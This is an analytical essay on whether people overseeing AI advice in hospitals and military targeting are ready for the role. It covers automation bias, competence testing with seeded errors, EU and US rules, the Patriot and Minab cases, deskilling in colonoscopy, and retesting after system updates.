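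Supervision protects patients only if the supervisor can disagree with both the doctor and the system. A senior who sees the recommendation and the junior's agreement on the same screen may approve them without further thought. Skitka's pairs similarly did no better than people working alone. The senior should look at the patient's data and form a view before seeing either. This takes time, and if juniors want help in 70 per cent of cases, as they did in the simulation, they will soon be waiting for reviews on a ward with one senior and several juniors.

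The supervised stage also produces less evidence than it seems to. If the system is wrong in one case in 20, a doctor who makes 100 supervised decisions will see about five errors. A doctor who catches only 70 per cent of errors would still catch all five about one time in six, so a clean record at this stage cannot replace the test with seeded errors. The hospital could add seeded errors to live work, though that raises separate safety questions.

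A doctor's level of authority should be able to go down as well as up. After a major update to the system or a long absence, a doctor could return to supervised decisions for a few weeks. If staff see this as routine, they are less likely to hide mistakes to avoid it.

### Decisions with no knowable right answer

All these tests depend on someone knowing which advice was wrong. Benk and Sokol (2026) argue in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* that for many serious decisions nobody knows this. They distinguish small-world problems, in which people know the options and possible consequences, from large-world problems, in which some of these are unknown or unknowable. They argue that measuring whether someone's trust in AI is well calibrated makes sense only in small worlds, because it assumes that a judge can say whether the AI was correct.

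In one example, a hiker in fog, with a storm approaching, asks an AI system which of two paths to take. The system correctly identifies the shorter one, but that path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and injures their head. The hiker might have done better to ask about shelter, wait for the fog to clear or turn back. Choosing between the two paths was easier than working out what the decision was about, and a test that presents a tidy case and a recommendation leaves out that harder task.

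Sepsis treatment raises the same problem, since nobody knows the ideal dose of fluid or vasopressor for a particular patient. Festor and colleagues found that physicians with identical information chose widely different doses. They therefore defined unsafe advice as doses that most clinicians would consider inappropriate, and had a panel of specialists confirm this. That is a reasonable way to identify extreme errors, but it does little to show whether physicians were wrong to stop 29 per cent of the safe advice, since some of them may have had a good reason to prefer another treatment.

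A system might one day recommend treatment that saves more lives but that most doctors would reject. An exam based on a panel's majority opinion would then fail the doctors who recognised the treatment's value. Festor and colleagues accept that staff will have to tell new but better advice from harmful advice, sometimes without an explanation from the system.

One reply is that examiners can score how a person decides even when they cannot score the decision. For the sepsis case, an examiner might ask:

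- Did the doctor identify the facts that mattered most, such as an infected and leaking heart valve?
- Did they consider at least one alternative to the recommended dose?
- Could they say what evidence would change their mind?
- Did they set a time to check whether the treatment was working?

Process scores can also reveal bad habits behind good results. As Verí notes, a person can skip a required check, still reach the correct answer, and pass a test scored only on answers.

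A list of good habits may be plausible but wrong. Festor and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 19 physicians. The physicians looked at the AI's screen 37 per cent more often when its advice was unsafe than when it was safe, but they did not look more at the chart, the monitor or the AI's explanations. An examiner who gave marks for rechecking the chart would have penalised many doctors who correctly rejected the unsafe advice. They had examined the patient minutes earlier and probably did not need to look again.

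Before using a score for a candidate's decision process, examiners should test it on cases with known answers and keep only the items that go with better decisions. Two examiners should score the same performance separately to see whether they agree. Even then, habits that help in clear cases may not help in unclear ones, and candidates may learn to recite alternatives they never seriously considered. Benk and Sokol add that people find it hard to call a decision good after it has ended badly, so examiners should score the process before they learn the outcome.

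Disagreement among experts limits what a test can certify, but testing is still useful. Doctors disagree about the best dose of a vasopressor, yet a panel of them could agree that giving much more of it to a patient whose blood pressure is already high is dangerous. A hospital can require staff to catch errors of that kind, using enough test cases to be confident in the result. For decisions that divide experts, such as when to evacuate a town or withdraw treatment, an organization can examine how the person reasons and require a second opinion, but it cannot certify what share of errors the person catches.

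## What rules require and what working conditions allow

The main European and American rules on AI advice require training or competence, but none sets a standard that a person must meet before making decisions. They also put no limit on caseloads, and a heavy caseload can keep well-trained staff from using what they learned.

### The EU AI Act

Three articles of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, concern readiness. Article 4 covers AI literacy, the skills and knowledge people need to use AI in an informed way and recognise its risks. It applies to organisations that supply AI systems and to those that use them at work.

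Until 27 July 2026, these organisations had to take measures to ensure, as best they could, a "sufficient level" of AI literacy among their staff. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus, then weakened this duty. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) compares the old and new wording. Organisations must now take measures to "support the development" of AI literacy, but need not guarantee any specific level in any individual. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes this as an obligation of means, so an employer must make an effort but does not have to achieve a result.

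The old version did not define "sufficient" either, so employers have not lost a clear standard. But a regulator could have used that word to set one, and the new text rules this out.

Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains in *AI literacy* that the law requires no standard course or certificate. It advises employers to keep records of their training, because a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of the duty of care, especially if it leads to harm. An attendance record protects the employer but doesn't show that staff can catch a wrong recommendation. The regulator also recommends evaluating the training regularly, and an employer could use that evaluation to test staff on real cases.

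Articles 14 and 26 come closer to addressing readiness but cover only systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Article 14 is mainly about design. According to the text that Mishcon de Reya reproduces, people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions and stay aware of automation bias. *EU AI Act human oversight*, a commentary on the article, adds that they must be able to interpret the output and to disregard or reverse it. It also describes how a supplier can fail to make this possible, such as by explaining the system's limits for developers instead of the person overseeing it.

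A requirement to make staff aware of automation bias is weak if a supplier can meet it with an on-screen reminder. In Skitka's experiment, one such reminder, the word "Verify", made no clear difference.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, as *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)* summarises it. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring readiness, but Article 26 does not define how to measure competence. Authority matters because, as the researcher Johannes Walter says in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, oversight at its most basic means being able to intervene or overrule the algorithm.

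The Digital Omnibus also postponed the high-risk duties. According to a timeline from FEDIL, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Some systems used by public authorities have until 2 August 2030. For now, European employers have to comply with the vaguest of the three articles but not the two more demanding ones.

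### American military rules

The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 covers weapons with autonomous or semi-autonomous functions. It calls for training that helps operators and commanders understand what such a weapon can and cannot do, but sets no common pass mark.

The directive was last updated in 2023. In May 2026 a senator asked Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, whether the department's rules were keeping pace with its spending on autonomous weapons. He replied that the directive "absolutely needs updating", according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. Software that gathers intelligence and suggests targets is not itself a weapon, so the directive's training requirements also may not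 cover everyone who acts on those suggestions.

The Political Declaration on military AI is broader, because its training clause covers personnel who "use or approve the use of" military AI. According to the text Kahn and colleagues quote, states should train these people to "sufficiently understand" the systems. The declaration is not legally binding, and the clause does not define "sufficiently".

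| Rule | Main duty | Pass standard for individuals | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 4 | Organisations support their staff's AI literacy | None | In force, as amended |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Suppliers design high-risk systems that people can oversee | None | Applies from December 2027 at the earliest |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Organisations choose overseers with competence, training and authority | None | Applies from December 2027 at the earliest |
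| Directive 3000.09 | Armed services train operators and commanders of weapons with autonomous functions | None | 2023 version; a senior official wants it updated |
| Political Declaration | States train people who use or approve military AI | None | Not legally binding |

A 2021 Pentagon memo also sets out six tenets for responsible AI. In KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), Alissa Czyz of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, points out that a memo is not a department instruction.

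The GAO reported on 14 October 2026 that the office responsible for putting these principles into practice had filled only three of its ten authorised posts as of February. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's responsible-AI plan were still incomplete in April. A working council on the subject did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. The Pentagon agreed with the GAO's recommendations to address the staffing shortage and give the council a charter, but officials had told the auditors they were unlikely to fill the posts during a reorganisation.

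The GAO also surveyed officials about ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously once it was in use. Some of the ten projects were at an early stage, and ten are too few to represent all of the Pentagon's projects.

None of this measures how well operators decide, but the shortage could affect their training. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University told Military Times that the shortage could make AI literacy harder to build throughout the force.

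In December 2023, the GAO found that nobody at the Pentagon was responsible for developing a qualification programme for its AI jobs, according to Focus Technica's *DOD needs to better identify AI personnel, GAO says*. Almost three years later, the GAO's recommendation that the department assign responsibility and set a timeline for identifying its AI workforce was still open, ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* reports. Even a complete programme might miss a commander who acts on AI advice but does not hold a specialist AI job.

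### Cases per hour

Suppose a full check of a case takes nine minutes. With time for a full check, a doctor who has taken a good course catches 90 per cent of a system's errors, and a colleague without the course catches 70 per cent. Without that time, either doctor can only glance at the case for one minute and catches no errors. Neither can tell beforehand which cases need checking.

Staff who handle *n* cases an hour have time to check *k* of them fully, where 9*k* + (*n* − *k*) = 60. This gives *k* = (60 − *n*)/8, up to a maximum of *n*.

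| Cases per hour | Share fully checked | Errors caught with the course | Errors caught without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 90% | 70% |
| 12 | 50% | 45% | 35% |
| 20 | 25% | 23% | 18% |
| 30 | 13% | 11% | 9% |

The course raises the share of errors the doctor catches by 20 percentage points at six cases an hour, but by only five points at 20 cases an hour. With 20 cases an hour, the trained doctor catches a far smaller share of the errors than an untrained colleague with six. A hospital that tested the trained doctor in a quiet room would record a 90 per cent catch rate, but the doctor might never match it on the ward.

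The figures in this example are invented. Real doctors can often guess which cases deserve more attention, and a reliable flag would help them do so. But the example shows why approval to act on AI advice should include a maximum caseload, and why the hospital should test people at that pace.

### Evidence and the power to refuse

Extra time helps only if staff can reach the evidence they need. A doctor who sees a risk score but cannot open the blood results behind it has nothing to compare the score with. The same is true of an officer who sees a target's label but not the date of the latest image. To find such gaps, an institution can give experienced staff a few cases with known errors and ask them to find evidence of the errors using only the screens and permissions they have at work. If experienced staff can't find it, training junior staff will not solve the problem.

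Staff also need to be able to act on what they find. *EU AI Act human oversight* lists requiring escalation for an override among the ways the power to overrule a system fails in practice. If accepting advice takes one click and rejecting it takes a form and a superior's signature, a busy person has a reason to accept it despite doubts.

The number of overrides is hard to interpret without knowing how often the advice was wrong. If a ward never overrides its system, the advice may be excellent, or the staff may have given up objecting. The hospital would need to review a random sample of accepted recommendations to find out which.

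### Accountability and blame

Holding people accountable can make them check advice more carefully, but the effect depends on what they have to answer for. In a 2000 study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, students did a simulated flying task with an automated aid. Those told that they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors. Students who answered only for a narrower part of the task, such as response times, did not show the same benefit.

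This is one of the few findings in which the same measure reduced both kinds of error. But the students already had the means to check every directive against reliable instruments, and accountability gave them a reason to do so.

In an earlier experiment by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), telling professional pilots that they were accountable made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation did check it more and make fewer errors, but this is a correlation, and careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable. Professionals may also feel accountable already, in which case another reminder adds little.

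Accountability can do harm if the blame is lopsided. Let *p* be the chance, in a person's own estimate, that the advice is wrong. Let *R* be the blame for overruling advice that turns out to be right, and *F* the blame for following advice that turns out to be wrong. Someone who only wants to avoid blame will overrule the advice when

*p* > *R* / (*R* + *F*)

Suppose a person wants to minimise the blame they can expect. If overruling good advice and following bad advice bring equal blame, they will overrule advice whenever they think it is more likely wrong than right. If overruling good advice brings four times as much blame, they will wait until they are 80 per cent sure that the advice is wrong, so a doctor who is only 70 per cent sure will follow it. If following bad advice brings four times as much blame instead, they will reject advice that they think has a 79 per cent chance of being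 right.

The formula exaggerates, since real people also care about patients and civilians, but it shows why training in judgement may not change behaviour. The doctor has judged the advice correctly and still has a personal reason to accept it, like the judges who preferred risk-assessment tools for their own protection. An institution can reduce this pressure by reviewing decisions on the evidence available at the time, whether or not the person followed the system. Without such a review, the operator can easily become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, blamed for a failure they had little control over.

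### Patriot and AEGIS

The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 show how training and working conditions can combine to produce a fatal decision. A British board of inquiry examined the loss of the Tornado, which a Patriot battery shot down as the aircraft was returning to its base in Kuwait. The Patriot system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and the equipment that should have identified it as friendly was not working. The Patriot crew believed they were under attack and had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

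Part of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had an incomplete picture of the surrounding airspace. The board found that their training had taught them to trust the system, had concentrated on generic threats, and had not prepared them well for false alarms. The board thought that if the crew had held fire, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its course changed.

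Better training could have given the crew a reason to doubt the label. But they would still have had only a minute to resolve that doubt, with poor access to independent evidence and their own lives at risk if they were wrong. The case therefore supports the conditions view as well as the training view.

The rule of trusting the system suited a different war. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriot's largely automatic way of operating was designed for heavy missile attacks. In Iraq the crews faced few missiles and a sky full of friendly aircraft. Suppose a system recognises every hostile missile but mistakes one friendly flight in 5,000 for a missile:

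- In a heavy attack with 1,000 missiles and 1,000 friendly flights, it raises 1,000 true alarms and an average of 0.2 false ones. The crew should almost always believe it.
- With ten missiles and 20,000 friendly flights, it raises ten true alarms and four false ones. More than a quarter of its alarms are now about friendly aircraft.

The system is equally accurate in both wars, so a crew could not judge how far to trust an alarm from the error rate alone. They would also need to know how many friendly aircraft were flying nearby. The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control, which meant changing the software and displays as well as the training.

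A warship has enough crew for several sailors to check each aircraft, as the Navy arranged for AEGIS, but a Patriot battery has far fewer people at its consoles. Summers (2026) points out in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* that automated air defences also work within narrow limits, against parameters that a person sets in advance. Much of the human judgement therefore happens before an attack, when there is time for it. The Navy's use of several sailors to check each aircraft is a sensible precaution, but nobody has measured its benefit, and it did not prevent the USS Vincennes from shooting down an airliner.

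### Speed in the Iran war

Armed forces have good reasons to want faster decisions. A crew under missile attack may have a minute or less. Even on the offensive, a force whose analysts deliberate too long may let a mobile launcher drive away and later fire on soldiers or a city. Michael told senators that a planned space-based interceptor might have to hit a Chinese hypersonic missile within 90 seconds of launch. Requiring a long human review in such cases would effectively ban self-defense.

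AI can also do work that used to require a large staff. Kahn and colleagues cite research on the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, where 20 people using the Maven Smart System performed about as well as a targeting cell with more than 2,000 support staff in the 2003 Iraq War.

In the 2026 war with Iran, Maven ran with Anthropic's LLM, Claude, and helped generate and prioritise targets, according to Summers. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, said that AI helped staff process vast amounts of information while people made the final decisions on what to strike. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that the United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

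The number of staff determines how much attention each target can get. If 2,000 people each worked a 12-hour shift to prepare 1,000 targets, they could spend an average of 24 person-hours on each. Twenty people could spend just over 14 person-minutes on each. These are not figures for the Iran campaign, whose planners had probably prepared many targets beforehand. Software that does 99 per cent of the work does not make up for the lost attention if the remaining one per cent includes the only check on whether a building is still a barracks.

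Faster software could also lead to more careful decisions. If Maven gathers in minutes what used to take hours, commanders could give analysts some of the saved time to check the result, or use all of it to strike more targets. Commanders and political leaders make that choice, and training does not give analysts the authority to make it.

### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, US missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The attack killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon has not published its investigation, so most of what the public knows about the findings comes from officials who spoke to Bloomberg.

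| Claim | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| The military's records were out of date | Officials describe this as a finding of the investigation. |
| Time pressure and cuts to civilian-protection staff contributed | Officials involved in the investigation told Bloomberg this. |
| Staff relied too heavily on AI | Officials describe this as a finding too. Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. |
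| An AI system chose the school as a target | The published reports do not establish this. |
| The strike was a war crime | A UN-backed fact-finding mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" so. This is not a court verdict, and the United States denies it. |

The Minab school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, and the main targeting database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. But satellite images showed walls, separate entrances and a playground, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*. An analyst had reportedly flagged changes at the site in 2019, but in a system that was not connected to that database, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*.

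Officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. If that is right, the failure looks more like an omission error (taking the absence of a warning as a sign that the intelligence had been checked) than a commission error (following a bad recommendation). Skitka's warning about automation bias did not reduce omission errors.

An old database entry could have led to this strike even without AI. The investigation may show that AI made the mistake more likely because staff checked less or had less time, but the size of any such effect is not known from public accounts. After the attack, Palantir built tools to re-examine the intelligence behind targets and flag inconsistencies. These tools could catch similar errors, though staff might rely on the flags in the same way.

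Witnesses at the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's congressional hearing on 16 September 2026, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). They feared that the person could end up doing little more than pressing an approval button, and called for specialised training. Their testimony is informed opinion and does not show how often this happens. If the reports about Minab are right, staff in that case would have needed current images and a connected database as well as training.

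A week later, Democratic lawmakers wrote to defence officials, concerned that the Pentagon had put adopting AI ahead of governing it (Briseño, 2026, *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations*). In October, sources told Bloomberg that Pentagon leaders intended to hold back the Minab report until after the November elections. Officials said the report had been nearly complete for months, but the Pentagon said the investigation was still under way. The House committee's defence bill would require the Pentagon to hand over the final report within 30 days of completion, and the Senate's draft also seeks its release. Until the report is released, trainers cannot build a reliable exercise from the case, because they do not know what evidence each person could see or how much time each person had.

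Summers argues that Western forces cannot keep their present form of oversight at machine speed, and that they should redesign it rather than abandon it. He wants governments to agree now on which judgements must remain human. In British targeting, for example, a legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful, and a policy adviser considers whether the military should carry it out.

The redesign could begin by separating deadlines that the enemy sets from those that commanders set. A crew facing an incoming missile cannot take another hour to decide, but if a potential target is a building that has stood in the same place for years, analysts can check it before the war starts and again when new images arrive. Someone needs to be responsible for these checks, with access to every relevant database and the authority to take the building off the target list.

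## How readiness declines after approval

A doctor who passes every test this year may not be ready next year, even on a ward with enough time and staff. Doctors can lose skill at doing the task without AI, they can stop checking the AI's advice after a long run of good advice, and the supplier can replace the system the hospital tested them on.

### Fading skill

If staff become less skilled at the task itself, they start with the right answer in fewer of the cases that the AI gets wrong. They will therefore catch fewer errors, but their correct-hold rate may not change, because it counts only cases they first judged correctly.

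The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen. They measured how often doctors working without AI found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. The rate fell from 28.4 per cent in the three months before AI was introduced (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4 per cent in the three months afterwards (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

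This observational study compared two periods, so anything else that changed that winter could explain the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. They examined 795 patients in the first period and 1,382 in the second. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or busier doctors may have searched less carefully. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they had no data on how long doctors spent searching.

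Regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones, may also explain part of the fall. The centre with the highest starting rate, 39.7 per cent, had the largest drop, at 12.1 points. The five female doctors' rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent, while the 14 male doctors' rate fell from 25.2 to 22.4 per cent, a drop that could easily be chance. A few doctors with high starting rates therefore account for most of the overall change. Doctors found advanced adenomas and cancers about as often as before, but these were too rare to show whether doctors missed more of them.

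Even if the AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. The AI switched on or off automatically according to the date, and they still did nearly half their examinations without it. Doctors with decades of experience are unlikely to forget how to find adenomas after three months of working this way. They may instead have grown used to the AI's markers and searched less actively on days without them. Budzyń and colleagues similarly suggest that relying on AI leaves doctors less motivated and less focused when it is off.

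Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such fall in Norway. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of examinations before AI and 27.2 per cent afterwards. The seven less experienced doctors found one in 31.9 per cent before AI, 39.5 per cent with it and 36.3 per cent afterwards. Once Pedersen and colleagues allowed for differences between individual doctors, the less experienced group's results before and after AI were almost the same.

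The doctors in the Norwegian trial had stopped using AI altogether, whereas the Polish doctors still used it on other days, so the trial is not a direct replication. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once doctors stop using AI. Their trial also left out smaller polyps, and its results are compatible with a fall from 29.7 to about 26 per cent across all 13 doctors. The less experienced doctors took almost two years on average to reach the last phase, so ordinary learning could have hidden some loss.

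A three-year Japanese study of 53 doctors resembles the Polish one more closely, because it measured work without AI during a period when AI was in use. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), doctors who already had high detection rates kept improving in examinations without AI, and the others showed no significant change. But Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors can improve over three years for reasons unrelated to AI. Together, the three studies do not establish that AI causes a lasting loss of skill, but they give hospitals a reason to measure it.

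### Long reliable service

A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues quote, reports that people make more automation-bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Automation of varying accuracy also fails more often overall, so the comparison cannot show whether the variation or the number of failures keeps people alert. It also does not show how quickly staff relax over months of real work.

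*Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* adds that people are least likely to catch errors when they are using a generally reliable system while handling several tasks at the end of a shift. The effect is reportedly strongest when the system advises that a case is normal. Sánchez describes a small experiment that shows how many cancers a less thorough search can miss. In cases that the AI missed, ten British breast-screening readers detected a median of 71 per cent of cancers without AI, but only 39 per cent with its prompts. The test contained unusually many AI errors and did not follow readers over time, so it shows the danger of a missing prompt but not the effect of using AI for a long period.

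Staff may check less because they rarely find errors, not necessarily because they are lazy. Suppose a full check takes nine minutes and always exposes an error. If the system is wrong in one case in 20, staff find an error for every three hours of checking. If it is wrong in one case in 500, they find one for every 75 hours. Those 75 hours may still be worthwhile if the error would kill someone, but staff see little reward for them. Once they stop checking, they also can't tell if errors become more common.

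A long period without complaints is poor evidence that a system is reliable. According to Sánchez, hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, before anyone evaluated it independently. Researchers then examined 38,455 hospital stays and found that the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and about 88 per cent of its alerts were false. Staff who see alerts one patient at a time cannot work out these rates, so the hospital has to calculate them from its records.

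### A new version of the system

In the original 100-case example, the person was right in 76 cases alone and in 85 with the AI's advice. The AI itself was right in 86. Suppose the supplier releases a version that is right in 96. The person's skill and habits stay the same, with a correct-switch rate of 0.60 and a correct-hold rate of 0.70.

| First judgement and advice | Cases with old AI | Correct in the end | Cases with new AI | Correct in the end |
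|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 66 | 66 | 73 | 73 |
| AI alone right | 20 | 12 | 23 | 13.8 |
| Person alone right | 10 | 7 | 3 | 2.1 |
| Both wrong | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 85 | 100 | 88.9 |

The final score rises by almost four points, so a hospital that looks only at results will think the update went well. But the person now scores about seven points below the AI alone, compared with one point below before the update. With the old version, the person lost eight cases by overruling good advice and gained seven by overruling bad advice. With the new one, they lose 9.2 and gain only 2.1. The share of their overrulings that are right has fallen from nearly half to less than one in five.

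A person who holds correctly in 70 per cent of cases needed a correct-switch rate of 0.65 to match the old version of the AI, and needs 0.91 to match the new one. The same habits that were almost good enough with the old version are now clearly inadequate.

Overruling should become rarer because a disagreement is now stronger evidence that the person is wrong. The old AI was right in 20 of the 30 disagreements, and the new one is right in 23 of 26. Suppose a doctor who disagrees with the system notices an odd laboratory value, and that such values are four times as common in disagreements where the AI is wrong as in those where it is right. The odds that the AI is wrong are:

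- 4 × 10/20 with the old version, or 2 to 1, so the doctor should overrule it.
- 4 × 3/23 with the new version, or about 1 to 2, so the doctor should follow it.

This assumes that both kinds of mistake do equal harm. If following bad advice could kill the patient and overruling good advice would only cause a delay, the doctor should still overrule on weaker evidence.

The new system's mistakes may also differ in kind. The three cases that only the person now gets right may not be among the ten that only the person got right before. If the old version often missed sepsis in elderly patients and the new one does not, a doctor who learned to distrust it with those patients will now reject good advice. Nobody has taught the doctor where the new version fails, either. Approval therefore shows that someone could work with the old version's accuracy and errors, which the new version may not share.

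People may adjust to changes in an aid's accuracy by themselves, but probably too slowly. In the colour-judging experiment by Holland and colleagues, the aid's accuracy rose by ten percentage points with each block of 50 images. The share of disagreements in which people switched to the aid's answer rose by only about two points per block, and that increase could have been due to chance. Holland and colleagues suspect that feedback would help people judge their own performance, but hospital staff often get little feedback too.

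### Scheduled work without AI

A hospital could ask staff to do some of their work without AI, which would keep them in practice and show the hospital how well they perform alone, but some patients would lose the benefit of the AI. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. If a centre with that benefit did 100 of every 1,000 colonoscopies without AI, its doctors would miss adenomas in about eight more patients.

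The evidence that doing some work without AI would preserve skill is weak. The Polish doctors' detection rate without AI fell even though they did nearly half their examinations without it. The Norwegian doctors' results held up after they stopped using AI, but the trial did not compare different schedules. Sánchez proposes regular audits of how clinicians perform without AI, and acknowledges that researchers still need to test whether the audits work.

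Routine results are also a slow way to spot decline in one person. A hospital would need about 820 colonoscopies by the same doctor in each period to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. Testing the doctor on past cases with known answers would give a clearer result sooner and put no patient at risk, but it would not show whether the doctor searches as carefully in routine work.

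Where the task allows, staff could instead record their own answer before seeing the AI's, so every patient would still benefit from the AI. But this may not fully replace working without AI, because readers in a mammography experiment cited by Budzyń and colleagues detected less when they expected AI support.

### Retesting after updates

Pilots and reactor operators renew their qualifications on a schedule, but an AI system can change at any time, so an update should trigger a review. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita call for maintaining qualification standards, but their recommendation is not evidence that retesting prevents errors. The main reasons for retesting are the arithmetic above and the risk that old warning signs will mislead staff.

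A better AI system can require a longer test. Suppose the hospital wants 95 per cent confidence that a doctor switches to the AI's answer in more than 90 per cent of the cases where the doctor is wrong and the AI is right. The doctor would need to switch in 29 out of 29 such cases. A doctor who is right in 80 per cent of cases without the AI would have to judge about 145 correct recommendations to encounter 29 of them. Another 36 wrong recommendations would test whether the doctor keeps correct answers when the AI disagrees. At two minutes a case, the exam would take about six hours, so testing 200 doctors would take about 1,200 hours per update.

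Choosing harder cases would help. If the doctor misjudges half of the cases with correct advice, 58 such cases are enough, and the whole test takes just over three hours. But examiners would also need 36 real errors for the other part of the test, which would mean running about 257 past cases through a system that is wrong 14 per cent of the time, or 900 through one that is wrong 4 per cent.

A hospital could reserve the full test for updates that change the AI's advice in important ways. Before switching, it could run the old and new versions on the same past cases and review every case where the advice changed. If there were few changes and they showed no new kind of error, a short briefing might be enough. If the new version failed on different patients or was much more accurate, staff would need practice with it and a new test. Nobody has established how large a change should require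 a new test.

The hospital could also combine several small updates into one so that staff retest less often. In the example, however, every month of delay would leave patients with an AI that is wrong in 14 cases out of 100 instead of 4.

### Seeded errors in live work

Airport security has a similar problem, because screeners rarely see a real bomb or gun. Software inserts false images of weapons into X-ray pictures of real bags to keep screeners alert and measure their performance. The screener learns soon afterwards whether they caught the false threat.

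A hospital could do something similar with AI advice, but it should not attach false recommendations to real patients, because a doctor might act on one before anyone stepped in. In radiology, it could put past scans with wrong advice into the reading queue and remove them before a report reaches a patient's record. Some should be scans on which the AI missed a cancer. On an emergency ward, staff would quickly see that an inserted patient did not exist, so simulations would be safer. An army that inserted a false target would need to ensure that the target never reached anyone able to fire on it.

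The evidence for using this method with AI advice is indirect. Lyell and Coiera's review suggests that people stay more alert when a system's accuracy varies. In Bahner and colleagues' experiment, people who had only heard about failures became much better at noticing missed alarms after experiencing one. But that improvement appeared within a single session, so it does not show how often staff would need to see a seeded error. Airports use false threat images, so the method is practical there, but this does not show that it would improve decisions made with AI.

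Seeded errors take time and can distort what staff believe about the system. Suppose the hospital adds four wrong recommendations to every 100 real cases in the example with the new AI. A person working alone would get about three of the four right, so the AI would seem to be right in 23 of 29 disagreements (79 per cent) instead of 23 of 26 (88 per cent). Some staff would start to reject good advice. The hospital can limit this by promptly revealing each seeded error and regularly telling staff how often the system is wrong on real cases.

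Seeding fewer errors would distort those beliefs less but also produce less evidence about each person. A radiologist who reads 100 scans a week and encounters one seeded error a week would need 29 weeks to encounter 29. By then, the supplier might have updated the system again.
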